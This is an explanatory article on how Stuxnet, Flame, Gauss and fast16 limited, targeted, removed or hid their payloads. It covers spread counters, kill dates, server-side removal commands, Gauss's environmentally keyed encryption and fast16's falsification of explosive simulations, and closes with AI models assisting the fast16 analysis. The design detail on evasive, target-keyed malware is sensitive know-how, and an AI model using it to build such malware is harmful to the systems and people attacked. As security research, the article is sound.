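Stuxnet could have spread this far even if every recovered rule worked as written. The USB counter limits how many computers one stick can infect, but not the number of sticks. If a stick infects three computers, each of those computers infects one new stick, and no two sticks reach the same computer, then the first round adds 3 computers, the second 9 and the third 27. After ten rounds, Stuxnet has infected 88,572 computers without any stick exceeding its limit.

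The 21-day rule has the same weakness. Three weeks after a computer is infected, the rule stops it from infecting more sticks, but a computer infected on the twentieth day starts its own 21-day period. Neither rule restricts copying over a network. The end date applied to every copy, but it was still just over two years away when VirusBlokAda reported the program.

No recovered rule on spreading names a country, a company or a network. Stuxnet's network methods work only over local networks, but it still spread beyond the organisations where it started, and the 12,000 logged infections involved 1,800 different domain names. Symantec concluded that the program had escaped through the original organisations' work with partners. Insiders later gave their own accounts of why it escaped. The target test would have kept the payload off most of these machines' controllers, but it didn't stop Stuxnet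 from infecting the machines themselves.

The same rules could also produce very different results. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the logged infections. The attackers released a nearly identical version in April, infecting the organisation they had used in March as well as others, but it spread much less. Symantec suggested that the March copy might have started in a department with looser security, or that the samples were unrepresentative. An outsider with only the code could have worked out how Stuxnet chose which USB sticks to infect, but not how many computers it would reach.

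The logs provide evidence of where the program had been, which the code could not, but little evidence of where it would go next. By 2012, its spread depended on more than its own rules. Byres thought that antivirus products had largely stopped it within a month of its discovery, so a lack of new infections in the summer of 2012 would not have shown that the end date worked.

### A date that an update could change

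Stuxnet's installer code contains a fixed rule to stop installing after a cutoff date, but the date itself is stored separately in a configuration block. An analyst who reads only the instruction learns that there is a cutoff, but not when it is. The cutoff is 24 June 2012 for blocks whose eight date bytes encode that date.

Stuxnet's operators could supply a different configuration block in several ways. Stuxnet contacted two command servers, which could send back any program for it to run. Copies on a local network compared version numbers, and the older copy replaced itself with the newer. An infected Step 7 project could also carry an update to a computer with no network connection. The installer looked for configuration data in two places and used the more recent. Symantec found that the block included a switch that made Stuxnet infect USB sticks without checking a stored time, so an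 update could turn off that check without changing the code.

Symantec had not seen the operators send additional programs through the servers, and others took over the server addresses after the discovery. This closed the operators' most direct route to infected machines, but neighbouring machines could still pass newer copies to each other. A newer copy brought in on a USB stick could therefore have spread across an isolated network without appearing in Symantec's traffic data.

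The attackers changed at least one limit between versions. Symantec noted that the April 2010 variant stops spreading by USB later than the March one, but didn't give the new date. McDonald and colleagues list 24 June 2012 as the stop date for all the later versions. Both could be right if the April variant kept the installer's deadline and changed only the date for USB sticks, since the configuration block has separate fields for the two. In that case, an infected computer might have kept copying Stuxnet to USB sticks after June 2012, but those copies would not have installed. Symantec also had a driver that probably came from a fourth variant, but nobody had recovered the program that installed it, so that variant's end dates remained unknown.

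## Flame: removal on the operators' command

Flame had no end date. When Kaspersky announced the program on 28 May 2012, it reported many timers in the code, which tracked activity such as connections to the command servers and the frequency of data theft, but "no suicide timer". The operators could end an infection by sending the machine a removal module called browse32. CrySyS Lab's comparison table lists a deactivation timer for Stuxnet and its relative Duqu, and "self-kill logic inside" for Flame.

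The operators also chose the victims as they went along. An infected machine regularly contacted a command server to deliver stolen data and collect instructions, so the operators could study it before deciding what to do with it. According to Kaspersky, they infected several dozen machines at a time, examined the data, uninstalled Flame from the machines that did not interest them and then infected some more, which kept the total roughly constant. Kaspersky saw no pattern in the kinds of victim, who ranged from private individuals to state organisations and universities. Because people made this selection, an analyst looking in the code for a target test like Stuxnet's would not have found it.

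### Which limits were automatic

Flame's automatic rules mostly concerned spreading. Kaspersky thought that Flame did not spread by default and appeared to copy itself only on the operators' command. Flame had two modules for infecting USB sticks, but Kaspersky never saw them used, apparently because they were disabled in the configuration.

Flame could also pose as a source of Windows updates for other computers on the same network. Kaspersky could read the start condition for MUNCH, the module that did this. A setting named MUNCH.SHOULD_RUN had to be "True", and the machine had to be running none of the antivirus programs, firewalls or network monitors on a stored list.

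Most of the infection routines counted their attacks and stopped at a set number. CrySyS Lab published part of the database in which Flame queued its planned attacks, and it includes a yes-or-no field called `ignore_max`, set to "no" by default. The name suggests that an operator could exempt an attack from the maximum, though CrySyS Lab did not explain the field.

The operators could change all these settings after installation. In *Snack Attack*, Gostev describes a central registry of thousands of options that controlled the spreading modules and made them easy to reconfigure. CrySyS Lab also recovered a file that lists settings with their old and new values, including a command server address that was replaced with another. So a captured configuration shows only how the operators had configured Flame on one machine at one time. Even if USB spreading was off in that copy, it could have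 been on in another copy, or turned on a week later on the same machine.

### SUICIDE and browse32.ocx

Flame carried its own removal component, SUICIDE. The settings file that CrySyS Lab recovered names more than 70 files for it to delete, in entries like this one:

```
SUICIDE.RESIDUAL_FILES.B13 [NoValue] -> %windir%\system32\soapr32.ocx
```

The change from "no value" to a file path suggests that the operators could extend the list as they added modules.

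In 2012 the operators instead used a file called browse32.ocx. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012) reported that Symantec caught the removal command on decoy machines it kept infected with Flame. Late in the week of Kaspersky's announcement, the decoys asked their server for instructions as usual, and it sent them the file. According to Symantec's account, which Legal Insurrection quoted, the operators could still do this after the publicity because they controlled at least a few servers. They had also kept the servers' domain registration accounts, so they could move the domain names to a new hosting company.

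The module had two functions, according to the Symantec post quoted in PCR's *Booby-trapped computers catch suicide code*. EnableBrowser prepared the machine, and StartBrowse removed Flame. StartBrowse went through a long list of files and folders, deleted each file it found and then overwrote the disk with random characters. The overwriting made the files unrecoverable, since deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk for a while. The module probably overwrote only the space that Flame's files had occupied. Symantec's wording, quoted in ITPro's *Symantec puts Flame virus on suicide watch*, could be taken to mean that it erased the whole disk, but Symantec also called it an uninstaller that tried to leave no trace, and a wiped computer would be conspicuous.

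Symantec dated the latest version of the module to 9 May 2012, 19 days before Kaspersky's announcement. It did not know why the attackers had written a separate module when SUICIDE could already delete and overwrite files, as IT World Canada reported. Seven years later, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler (2019), in *Flame 2.0*, suggested that the attackers might have developed it in a hurry. They thought it a clumsy tool, because it gave researchers a full list of the files and folders that the operators wanted to hide. (They call it the SUICIDE module, a name that Symantec kept for the built-in component.)

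The built-in list also gave researchers a lead. One entry was `watchxb.sys`, a file that Flame had used until August 2010. Kaspersky searched for the file, found a copy in early June 2012 and decoded it. The file contained the name of a program that Kaspersky had never seen, which turned out to be a small, independent spying tool. Kaspersky called it miniFlame.

The browse32.ocx module did not remove miniFlame. On a machine with both programs, it would have deleted Flame but left miniFlame working and taking orders from the same operators. Of the 15 machines with miniFlame that Kaspersky had recorded by the end of September, four had also had Flame. Kaspersky and its partners had taken over several of the attackers' domain names and pointed them at their own server, known as a sinkhole. Between 28 May and 30 September, the sinkhole received almost 14,000 connections from copies of miniFlame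 at nearly 90 IP addresses.

### What the command servers added

The decoy machines recorded what a server sent, but not the rules that determined what it sent. Kaspersky's *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers* revealed those rules in September 2012, after Kaspersky examined server disks with Symantec and two other partners. Much of the evidence was available because the attackers had made mistakes. The operators had locked themselves out of one server, leaving stolen files and the web logs on it. A script meant to wipe a server's records and then delete itself had the wrong file name in its last line, so it failed to delete itself.

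An operator gave a command by uploading an archive to the server. The name of the file determined who would receive the command and in what order:

```
<random_number>_<user_type>_<user_id>_<priority>.<file extension>
```

Operators could send commands to one victim or all of them, and could use the priority number to make a machine send its data before removing Flame.

On one server, the script that answered infected machines differed from the versions elsewhere. The attackers had put a copy there on 14 May 2012, and it contained an additional rule, which in simplified form is:

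```
if no other module is waiting for this client:
    send SHREDER
```

The attackers internally called the removal module SHREDER. The removal rule is as easy to read as the date check in Stuxnet's installer, but it was on the server, so a captured copy of Flame would not have contained it.

According to *Coders Behind the Flame Malware Left Incriminating Clues on Control Servers* (Zetter, 2012), the attackers set up another server on 18 May specifically to deliver browse32. The first infected machine contacted it within about five hours. The server ran for about a week and handled a few hundred machines.

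These dates put the start of the removal up to two weeks before anyone announced Flame, although The Register had described the command as an apparent reaction to the publicity. The decoys caught only a late stage of the removal. Symantec's Vikram Thakur told the Los Angeles Times' *Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers* (2012) that the attackers were trying to cover their tracks, and he may well have been right about the motive.

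The operators may have noticed Kaspersky's investigation, since one of Kaspersky's infected test machines had connected to a Flame server around 12 May. That would help explain the changes of 14 and 18 May, but not the module's date of 9 May, if that date is genuine. Flame's makers falsified the dates on many of their files, but 9 May fits well with a server starting to send out the module on 14 May.

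The servers also gave a better idea of Flame's reach. Between 25 March and 2 April 2012, infected machines contacted one of them from 5,377 internet addresses, 3,702 of them in Iran and 1,280 in Sudan. Kaspersky had not previously seen many infections in Sudan. It now estimated more than 10,000 victims in total, though later that year, in its analysis of miniFlame, it put Flame's share at about 5,000 to 6,000. The server code handled four kinds of client, which the attackers called SP, SPE, FL and IP. FL was Flame, SPE was miniFlame, and the other two were unknown.

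Much remained hidden even with the disks in hand. The operators downloaded and removed the stolen data every 30 minutes. eWeek's *Flamer Malware Spied on Middle East for More Than Five Years* reported that the server encrypted incoming files so that only someone with the attackers' private key could read them, and that Symantec could not read the update packages waiting for victims either.

### Being able to stop and deciding to stop

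An analyst with an infected test machine and a copy of browse32.ocx can establish that Flame is removable by running the module and checking which files are gone. If she repeats the test enough times on other versions of Windows and looks for leftovers, she has good evidence that the removal works.

An analyst cannot tell from Flame's removal module whether or when the operators will send it to a particular machine. A copy of Stuxnet with the end date of 24 June 2012 would stop installing itself without any further decision, unless an update changed the date. Flame would keep spying on an infected machine until somebody chose to end it, so predicting when it would stop meant predicting what its operators would do. Kaspersky had seen them uninstall Flame from machines that did not interest them, which made further removals likely but also suggested that they would keep it on the machines they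 valued most.

Flame's removal module went only to computers that contacted a server the attackers still controlled. Computers that stayed offline received neither the removal module nor any others. Researchers had by then taken over many of the domain names, and each takeover closed a channel the operators could have used to send new modules, but also to send the removal command.

### Flame 2.0

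Most researchers thought the events of 2012 had ended Flame and stopped looking for it. In April 2019, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler of the security company Chronicle announced that they had found a newer version.

Guerrero-Saade and Cutler dated the Flame samples using a mistake by Flame's makers, who usually falsified the files' compilation dates. Some files included code from PuTTY, a free program for logging in to other computers. If that code is compiled without a version number, it includes the date and time of its own compilation. A program cannot be older than a library inside it, so this is the earliest date on which the file could have been compiled. CrySyS Lab had noticed one such date, 31 August 2011, in 2012 but attributed it to a different library. Most of the samples that Guerrero-Saade and Cutler checked had dates between October 2009 and August 2011, but four had dates of 13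 February or 30 March 2014, nearly two years after the removal.

The method gives only the earliest possible date. The latest is October 2016, by which time samples of the new version had appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, according to ITPro's *Complex Flame malware 'faked its own death'*. Guerrero-Saade and Cutler thought the attackers had probably used it between 2014 and 2016. They said it was clearly built on Flame's source code, with a similar main component that runs scripts and directs other modules. They only suspected that the four files dated 2014 were some of those modules. The attackers could have forged these dates too, but they had no obvious reason to pick a year when everyone thought Flame was dead.

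ITPro's headline goes further than this evidence supports. Somebody kept the source code and built a new version from it, which refutes the belief that the removal had ended the programme. But this does not show that the operators were already planning a return when they sent out browse32.ocx. They may have intended to stop and changed their minds, or other people may have taken over the code. Even a perfect analysis of the 2012 module could not have settled this, because the module deleted files on victims' machines, not the attackers' copies of the source code.

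Flame 2.0 is also harder to examine. The original Flame encrypted its modules with a simple cipher that analysts could undo. The main components of the new version each carry five blocks of data encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher that nobody is known to have broken. The key is not in the file, so the operators have to supply it each time they start the program. Guerrero-Saade and Cutler could identify some functions from the unencrypted parts, including access to the computer's audio input, a check for certain antivirus products and probably a way to move to other machines. Because they could not read the encrypted blocks, they could not tell whether Flame 2.0 had a new SUICIDE component, or even an end date. In March 2026 Malpedia, a malware research catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, still listed no later paper devoted to Flame 2.0.

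## Gauss: a target test hidden by encryption

Flame 2.0 could not decrypt its main components until its operators supplied a key. Gauss needs no operator to decrypt its encrypted payload, because it computes the key from the names of folders on the victim's computer. This technique, called environmental keying, encrypts a payload under a key computed from features of the intended target machine. Analysts can read the code that looks for the key, so they know exactly how the target test works, but not which computers pass it or what the payload would do there.

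### The USB module

The payload travels with a module called Godel, which infects USB sticks. When somebody opens an infected stick on another computer, code on the stick exploits the same Windows shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used. It records the computer's network settings, running programs and other details in a hidden file on the stick. If someone later plugs the stick into a computer infected with Gauss, Godel copies the file off the stick, so the operators could collect data from machines with no internet connection.

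Some of the module's limits are as easy to read as Stuxnet's. According to Kaspersky, Godel exits if it finds certain antivirus products or Windows 7 with Service Pack 1. The code on each stick has a counter that starts at 30 and drops by one each time it runs from there. At zero, the code deletes itself and leaves only the stolen data. Kaspersky thought the counter kept infected sticks from circulating long enough for anyone to notice them.

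Only a few "special" versions of the code on the USB stick contain the encrypted payload. It consists of three short sections, one of code and two of data, and a larger block that is probably the main part. Kaspersky thinks the code section decrypts the larger block and runs it.

### How the program looks for its key

The search relies on 128-bit hashes, which Gauss computes from folder names with a function called MD5. Even a slight change to the input gives an unrelated hash, and there is no practical way to recover an unknown input from its hash. MD5 has a known weakness, but it only helps an attacker construct two inputs with the same hash. A salt is a string of bytes that a program adds to the input before hashing, so that the same input gives different hashes under different salts.

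Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out the procedure. On each computer, the code:

1. lists the entries in the Path setting, which holds the folders where Windows looks for programs
2. adds every folder in Program Files whose name begins with a character above "z" in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters
3. forms all possible pairs from this list
4. joins the two names in a pair, adds a 16-byte salt, computes the MD5 hash, and then hashes the result another 10,000 times
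5. compares the final hash with a value stored in the file, and exits if no pair matches
6. if a pair does match, joins the same two names to a second salt and a small counter, hashes them in the same way, and turns the result into a key for a cipher called RC4
7. decrypts the first section, checks that a known number appears in it, and repeats the last two steps for the other sections with the counter raised by one each time

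It then runs the code section.

Kaspersky published a worked example so that others could check their own versions of the procedure. The pair consists of a Google Chrome folder belonging to a user called john and an invented folder called `~dir1`. With the first salt from one of the captured samples, it gives the upper of these two hashes, while the lower one is the value stored in that sample:

```
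example pair:  76405ce7f4e75e352c1cd4d9aeb6be41
stored value:  758ea09a147dcbcad6bd558be30774de
```

A computer with only these two names would fail the test. An analyst also can't tell from the hashes how close a guess was, because a guess with one wrong letter produces a result that looks as unrelated to the stored value as any other wrong guess.

The program uses a second salt because the first hash is stored in the file, where anyone can read it. If that hash were the key, every captured copy would contain the key to its own payload. Hashing the names again with a different salt produces a key that is not stored in the file.

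### Clueless agents

This design was about 13 years old when Gauss appeared. Riordan and Schneier (1998) described it in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, mainly for mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers and do work for their owners. An agent running on someone else's computer can't hide anything it carries, including a key. Riordan and Schneier therefore proposed leaving the key out and having the agent build it from data it finds in its environment.

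In one of their examples, an inventor wants to search a patent database without revealing her idea for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm. Her agent carries a salted hash of the five-word phrase "smoke detector with snooze alarm" and an encrypted instruction to report back to her. It hashes every five-word sequence in the database. If it finds the phrase, it can compute the key and decrypt the instruction. The database's owner can watch the whole search but will learn the idea only if the database already contains it.

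They also described a malicious use, a "directed virus" with encrypted instructions for one company's network. The virus queries the local network for its computers' names and hashes each name. The right name gives the key that decrypts the instructions. An analyst who captures the virus elsewhere can see this procedure but can't identify the company or read the instructions.

The scheme is weak because computers tend to have guessable names, so an analyst can run a dictionary attack, trying every entry in a long list of likely inputs. Riordan and Schneier therefore suggested deriving the key from several names at once. Suppose the target network has 1,000 computers and the whole internet has 100 million. The virus can feasibly try the billion groups of three names on its network, but an outsider who doesn't know the network would have to try 10^24 groups, which is infeasible.

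Encryption can also enforce an end date, but keeping the date secret isn't enough, because twenty years contain only about 7,300 days and an analyst could guess the right one almost at once. In Riordan and Schneier's solution, the program sends its end date to an outside server, which returns the key only if the date is still in the future. Once the date has passed, setting back the computer's clock doesn't help, although it would have restarted Stuxnet's installer. An outsider would still have to trust the server and assume that nobody had kept the key from an earlier request. Godel's key doesn't depend on the date, so a USB stick from 2011 whose counter had not run out could still unlock its payload today on the right computer.

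The French security company Quarkslab (2012) described several designs from the years between the paper and Gauss. One was Bradley, a virus that Eric Filiol proposed in 2005. It has several encrypted layers, each producing the key to the next, and it erases itself if the first check fails. Gauss is simpler, since the same pair of names opens all three sections. Quarkslab also pointed out that keying offers precision as well as secrecy, because only the target can decrypt the payload and run it. IBM's experimental DeepLocker later hid the condition inside a neural network.

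Because the key depends on an exact match, the payload stays locked on its intended target if an administrator renames one of the two folders or a new version of the software installs itself under another name. Riordan and Schneier also described a way around this problem, in which any three of five features, say, would be enough to build the key. Quarkslab saw no sign of this scheme in Gauss.

### What a search costs

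The program's own search is quick. A computer with 45 entries on its list, for example, would produce 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs, which need about 20 million hashes. A desktop processor from 2012 could test 14,000 pairs a second, so it would finish in about a seventh of a second.

An outsider doesn't have the list. Suppose she collects 100 million candidates for each half of the pair and can compute 100 billion hashes a second:

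```
10^8 × 10^8 = 10^16 pairs
10^16 × 10^4 = 10^20 hashes
10^20 / 10^11 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years
```

These figures are also illustrative. With a thousand times as much hardware, she would finish in under 12 days instead of 32 years.

Better hardware won't help her if the right names are missing from her lists. A Path entry can contain a user's name, as Kaspersky's example does, or a folder that exists in only one organisation. A program written for a single factory may never have appeared in any public catalogue. She would then test all 10^16 pairs and learn only that none of them was right.

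She also can't skip the names and guess the key directly. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) gives the key's length as 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Even if she could test keys at the same speed as hashes, trying them all would take about 10^20 years.

On the right computer, Gauss could decrypt its payload in less than a second. Boldizsar Bencsath of CrySyS Lab told Dark Reading that he did not expect anyone to break the encryption without more information from victims. Gauss itself gave the attackers a good source of such information. According to Kaspersky, its main module records the folders in Program Files, and its code on USB sticks records the environment variables, a group of settings that includes Path. The key is derived from Path and the Program Files folders. The operators may well have chosen the pair from data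 that Gauss or a related program had already stolen, though nobody has shown that they did. The command servers went offline in July 2012, before Kaspersky could watch a live infection and see what it sent.

### The public appeal and the cracking tool

Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success. In mid-August Kaspersky (2012) asked anyone interested in cryptography, reverse engineering or mathematics to help. It published the salts and stored hashes from four samples, along with up to 32 bytes from the start of each encrypted section, which let volunteers test guesses without a copy of Gauss.

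Each of the four samples has its own salts and stored hash. The same pair of names would therefore produce four different values, so comparing the hashes can't reveal whether the samples share a target. Bencsath warned that different victims might have received different payloads. Because the salts differ, a volunteer also has to hash every guess again for each sample. In the illustrative search, covering all four would take nearly 130 years.

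At the end of December 2012, Jens Steube, who wrote the well-known password-recovery program hashcat, released a free tool for the search. *oclGaussCrack* explains that the tool does the 10,000 rounds of hashing on a graphics card. One card of the time could test 489,000 pairs a second, or about 4.9 billion hashes. Kaspersky's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) called this a major breakthrough, more than 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor. If Kaspersky's "millions" of combinations meant ten million, the card could have tested them all again in about 20 seconds.

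The tool tests only the names that its user finds and supplies. Steube included one small program that discards folder names beginning with "z" or a lower character, and another that joins two lists into pairs. The only solution Steube shows is Kaspersky's example with `~dir1`.

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly reported finding the right pair or decrypting the payload. The lack of a report is weaker evidence of failure than it would be for most puzzles. Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg told Dark Reading in 2012 that even if his company broke the encryption, very few people would get to see the code. An intelligence agency would have even less reason to announce a solution.

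### What the readable code revealed

The clue about the folder name comes from the second step of the procedure. The code ignores folder names that begin with a letter from A to Z, as those of ordinary English-language programs do. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers wanted a very specific program, whose name began either with a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew or with a special symbol such as "~". Kaspersky's public appeal mentioned only the first possibility, which makes the clue sound more informative than it is. Greek, Cyrillic and Chinese characters and accented Latin letters such as "é" also come after "z" in Unicode.

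The clue also depends on one half of the pair being a program folder. In Kaspersky's description, the code forms pairs from a single combined list, so two Path entries could also match. Kaspersky's reading is probably right, because the attackers would have had no reason to include the folders if the target pair were two Path entries, but the procedure alone doesn't prove it.

Analysts could also see how large the payload was. Kaspersky thought the main block was big enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial control systems, and Schouwenberg said control systems with no internet connection came to mind. But a spying tool could be just as large, so the size rules out only payloads that would not fit.

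The locations of the infections do little to identify the target either. By the end of July 2012, Kaspersky had counted about 2,500 infected computers among its own customers, including 1,660 in Lebanon, 483 in Israel and 261 in the Palestinian territories. Gauss stole passwords from many of these machines whether or not they could unlock the payload, so the target could be among them or be a single computer reachable only by USB stick.

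Analysts could look up Stuxnet's device identifiers in a register, but no such register exists for the salted hash stored in Gauss. They can't interpret the hash until somebody guesses the names that produce it.

### A narrow test with an unknown target

Even so, outsiders can say more about where the payload will not run than they could for Stuxnet. Without knowing what the attackers were looking for, anyone who runs a computer can list its Path entries and program folders, put each pair through the published procedure and compare the results with the stored hashes. If nothing matches, those four samples cannot unlock their payloads on that computer as it is now set up.

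This is stronger than the usual evidence for a claim of "never", because a programming error is very unlikely to trigger the payload without the right key. An error could make Gauss skip its comparison, but it would then compute a wrong key and decrypt the sections into nonsense, and the check for a known number would almost certainly stop it. A wrong pair could also match the stored hash by accident, but this is extremely unlikely even across all 10^16 pairs in the illustrative search. The key would still be wrong, because the program computes it with a different salt.

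The code accepts only one combination of names out of an enormous number, but many computers can share that combination. If the right pair were a standard Windows folder and the default folder of a popular Arabic word processor, thousands of machines might unlock the payload. The failure of Kaspersky's search through known names and the trouble the attackers took are both reasons to expect few targets, but neither is a mathematical guarantee.

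A test hidden by encryption can still be broad. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* (2025) describes a program whose payload stays encrypted on any computer without a graphics processor. As with Gauss, decryption depends on the victim's computer, but a very large number of computers meet the condition. Outsiders could tell that the test was broad because they knew what it checked for, whereas with Gauss they know only that two names have to match exactly.

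The owner's check has practical limits too. Installing new software can add a Path entry or a program folder, so a computer that fails the test now might pass it later. A fifth sample could have a different stored hash. The result also covers only the encrypted payload, and the rest of Gauss would still steal passwords on a machine that failed the test. Gauss could also download new modules from its command servers while they were running. Nothing in the USB code would have stopped the operators from sending the same payload unencrypted to any infected computer that was online.

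Schouwenberg told Dark Reading that a successful attack on the encryption would reveal the payload but probably not the system configuration that the attackers were looking for. That is true for someone who obtains only the RC4 key. An analyst who found the key by guessing the names would have both, though she might know which program the attackers were looking for without knowing whose computer it was on.

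Decrypting the three small sections, which open together, might not be enough to decrypt the larger block. That block is encrypted separately, and nobody outside knows where its key comes from. Riordan and Schneier had suggested nesting, in which decrypting one part of a program reveals another that needs a different environmental key. If Gauss's designers used nesting, the payload would run on even fewer computers than the readable test allows.

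## fast16: three readings of one target test in 2026

Encryption still hides what the Gauss payload does. Analysts could read the payload instructions of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, but they needed three attempts in the spring of 2026 to work out what the payload was for.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis, *fast16* (2026), in April. The analysis describes two main components, a carrier called svcmgmt.exe that installs and spreads the program, and a payload called fast16.sys, a driver that runs in the core of Windows. The carrier's compile date is 30 August 2005 and the driver's is 19 July 2005, a little over two years before someone submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service.

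The name fast16 had leaked in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One file listed the drivers of other hacking operations that the agency's operators might come across, with advice on each. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal that October, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, one of the two researchers who announced Flame 2.0, found it in 2019. The sample was the carrier, which contains a file path left by the compiler that ends in `fast16.pdb`. When SentinelLABS published its analysis, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

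### The target test

The driver sits between Windows and its disks, so it sees each program file as Windows reads it. It waits until the desktop has opened and then looks for files that meet two conditions:

- the name ends in .EXE
- a piece of text beginning with "Intel" follows the last section header, near the start of the file

Intel's compiler often left such text there, so the attackers evidently knew which compiler had produced their target. In each file that qualifies, the driver applies 101 rules, most of which search for a pattern of bytes. SentinelLABS published many of the patterns, including this one:

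```
DF E0 F6 C4 41 A1 ?? ?? ?? ?? 74 5A
```

These instructions fetch the result of comparing two decimal numbers, load a value from memory, and jump 90 bytes ahead if the first number was larger. The question marks match any byte. Here they stand for a memory address, which can change whenever the developers compile a new version. When a pattern matches, the rule either records an address or replaces some of the program's instructions as they are loaded into memory.

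Many programs compare decimal numbers, and the pattern contains no product name. No public register lists such patterns, and the closest substitute was a large collection of old software.

### Matching the rules to old software

SentinelLABS turned the patterns into search rules and ran them over such a collection. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and all of them were specialised calculation tools. The strongest matches were with three packages:

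- LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions
- PKPM, a Chinese package for structural engineering
- MOHID, which models the movement of water

Unlike the other code that the driver inserts, one long block uses decimal arithmetic to scale the numbers in three arrays. SentinelLABS concluded that fast16 falsified calculations, but could not tell what the arrays represented. It focused particularly on LS-DYNA because public reports had linked it to Iranian research on explosives. SentinelLABS also asked other researchers to help identify the remaining targets.

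A search like this can only find software in the collection. AUTODYN, which Symantec named as a target in May, was not among the three candidates, and 20-year-old copies of such packages are hard to get. When asked about the physics software he had tracked down, Guerrero-Saade told Fountain that "you can't just buy it" (*Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, 2026).

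### A curve without units

Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, took up the block of arithmetic in Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published on 27 April. The block is a function of 1,104 bytes with a 170-byte table of settings. It watches a quantity in the running simulation and waits until that quantity has reached five times a reference value. It also keeps track of the highest value of a quantity so far and uses this to fix two thresholds. After that it changes the results according to a simple curve:

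```
below the start threshold:   leave the value alone
between the thresholds:      reduce it along a straight line
above the end threshold:     hold it at a fixed fraction
```

The settings included 60.0 and 48.0 as possible ends of the curve, fractions between 0 and 1 for its height, and a reference value of 19.0. Santamarta could tell that 60.0, 48.0 and 19.0 were in the same unit, but not which unit.

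Santamarta suggested, as a guess, that fast16 falsified the strength of a material so that engineers would overestimate how much load a part could bear. The arithmetic was consistent with this, because the same curve could apply to the load on a steel beam. Santamarta published the numbers hoping that somebody would recognise them.

### Recognising 19.0

Symantec's *Fast16* appeared within three weeks, on 16 May, together with an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute's president, the physicist David Albright, had helped match Stuxnet's frequencies to Iran's centrifuges. He recognised 19 as the density of solid uranium in grams per cubic centimetre. The WebElements reference page *Uranium* gives 19.05.

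With a unit for the 19, the other settings made sense too. Symantec found that the payload starts to falsify results when the simulated material reaches a density of 30. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?*, which Santamarta published in June, explains where that figure comes from. The code takes the density of the densest material in the simulation and multiplies it by a stored factor of 1.5789:

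```
30 / 19 = 1.5789
19.0 × 1.5789 = 30.0
```

So the stored factor is a second trace of the same two numbers. Albright also linked the value 30 to a change in how uranium behaves under shock.

The figure of 19 would have been weak evidence by itself, since gold and tungsten both have densities of about 19.3. Symantec had also found that the payload checks which mathematical models the user has selected. In LS-DYNA it looks for the numbers 2, 3 and 7, which stand for three models of high explosives. The payload therefore acts when a simulation includes explosives and a very dense material under extreme compression. According to the institute's analysis, published in Homeland Security Newswire as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, that material is far denser than the metals commercial users of these packages commonly study. Symantec and the institute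 concluded that the target was the simulation of nuclear detonations.

All three teams could read the code. By the end of April, Santamarta had published the shape of the curve, the factor of five and the 19.0, which was most of what Albright needed. Symantec added the check for explosives, but that number, too, could be interpreted only by people who knew how LS-DYNA labels its models. Symantec had needed similar help from specialists with Stuxnet, and in both cases the analysts made progress by publishing numbers they did not understand.

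### How narrow the test is

The code does not check for uranium. Symantec describes the starting density as 30, but in Santamarta's account it depends on the material. A simulation with a tungsten core would cross the threshold at 19.3 × 1.5789, or about 30.5, and the payload would treat it the same way as one with a uranium core. The analysts propose uranium to explain why somebody chose these numbers.

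The two accounts also differ on what the factor of five applies to. Symantec writes that certain attributes of the simulation must reach five times their initial value. In Santamarta's June analysis, the payload looks for a material whose density is more than five times a reference value, most probably the density of the explosive. If the explosive were TNT, at about 1.65 grams per cubic centimetre, the material would need a density above 8.25, so lead would pass and steel would narrowly fail.

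On either account, the test identifies a kind of calculation rather than a place, unlike the valve labels that tied Stuxnet's 417 payload to Natanz. Any laboratory that ran the right simulation on the right version of LS-DYNA would have passed fast16's test. Albright considers Iran the target because of the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers must have had, but he told Zero Day that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The code does not check for any of the evidence he cites for Iran over the others.

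The software versions do narrow the test somewhat. Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. A laboratory using another build might have been safe because the patterns would not have matched.

### What AI models did with the code

Zero Day reports that Guerrero-Saade and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk turned to AI after years of failing to decipher the program. Guerrero-Saade's own account, a SentinelLABS post of 22 July written with Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a smaller role for the models. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reprints the post with light editing. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to analyse the sample by themselves. At best they concluded that it was a rootkit, a program that hides other software on a computer. Most human analysts had made the same mistake at first,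 since a driver that intercepts file reads looks like a rootkit.

The models were more useful as assistants. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced analyst could do in 8 to 10 hours what had taken Kamluk three weeks.

SentinelLABS then turned the investigation into an eight-stage test, giving each model first the sample, then copies of the candidate software, and later the published analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to complete all eight stages in each of its three runs. In one run it found that some rules matched MOHID and PKPM as well as LS-DYNA, and proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility component. It then checked whether the matches in each program formed a working set of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but the matches in the other two were haphazard fragments, often triggered by code that the compiler generates for many kinds of programs.

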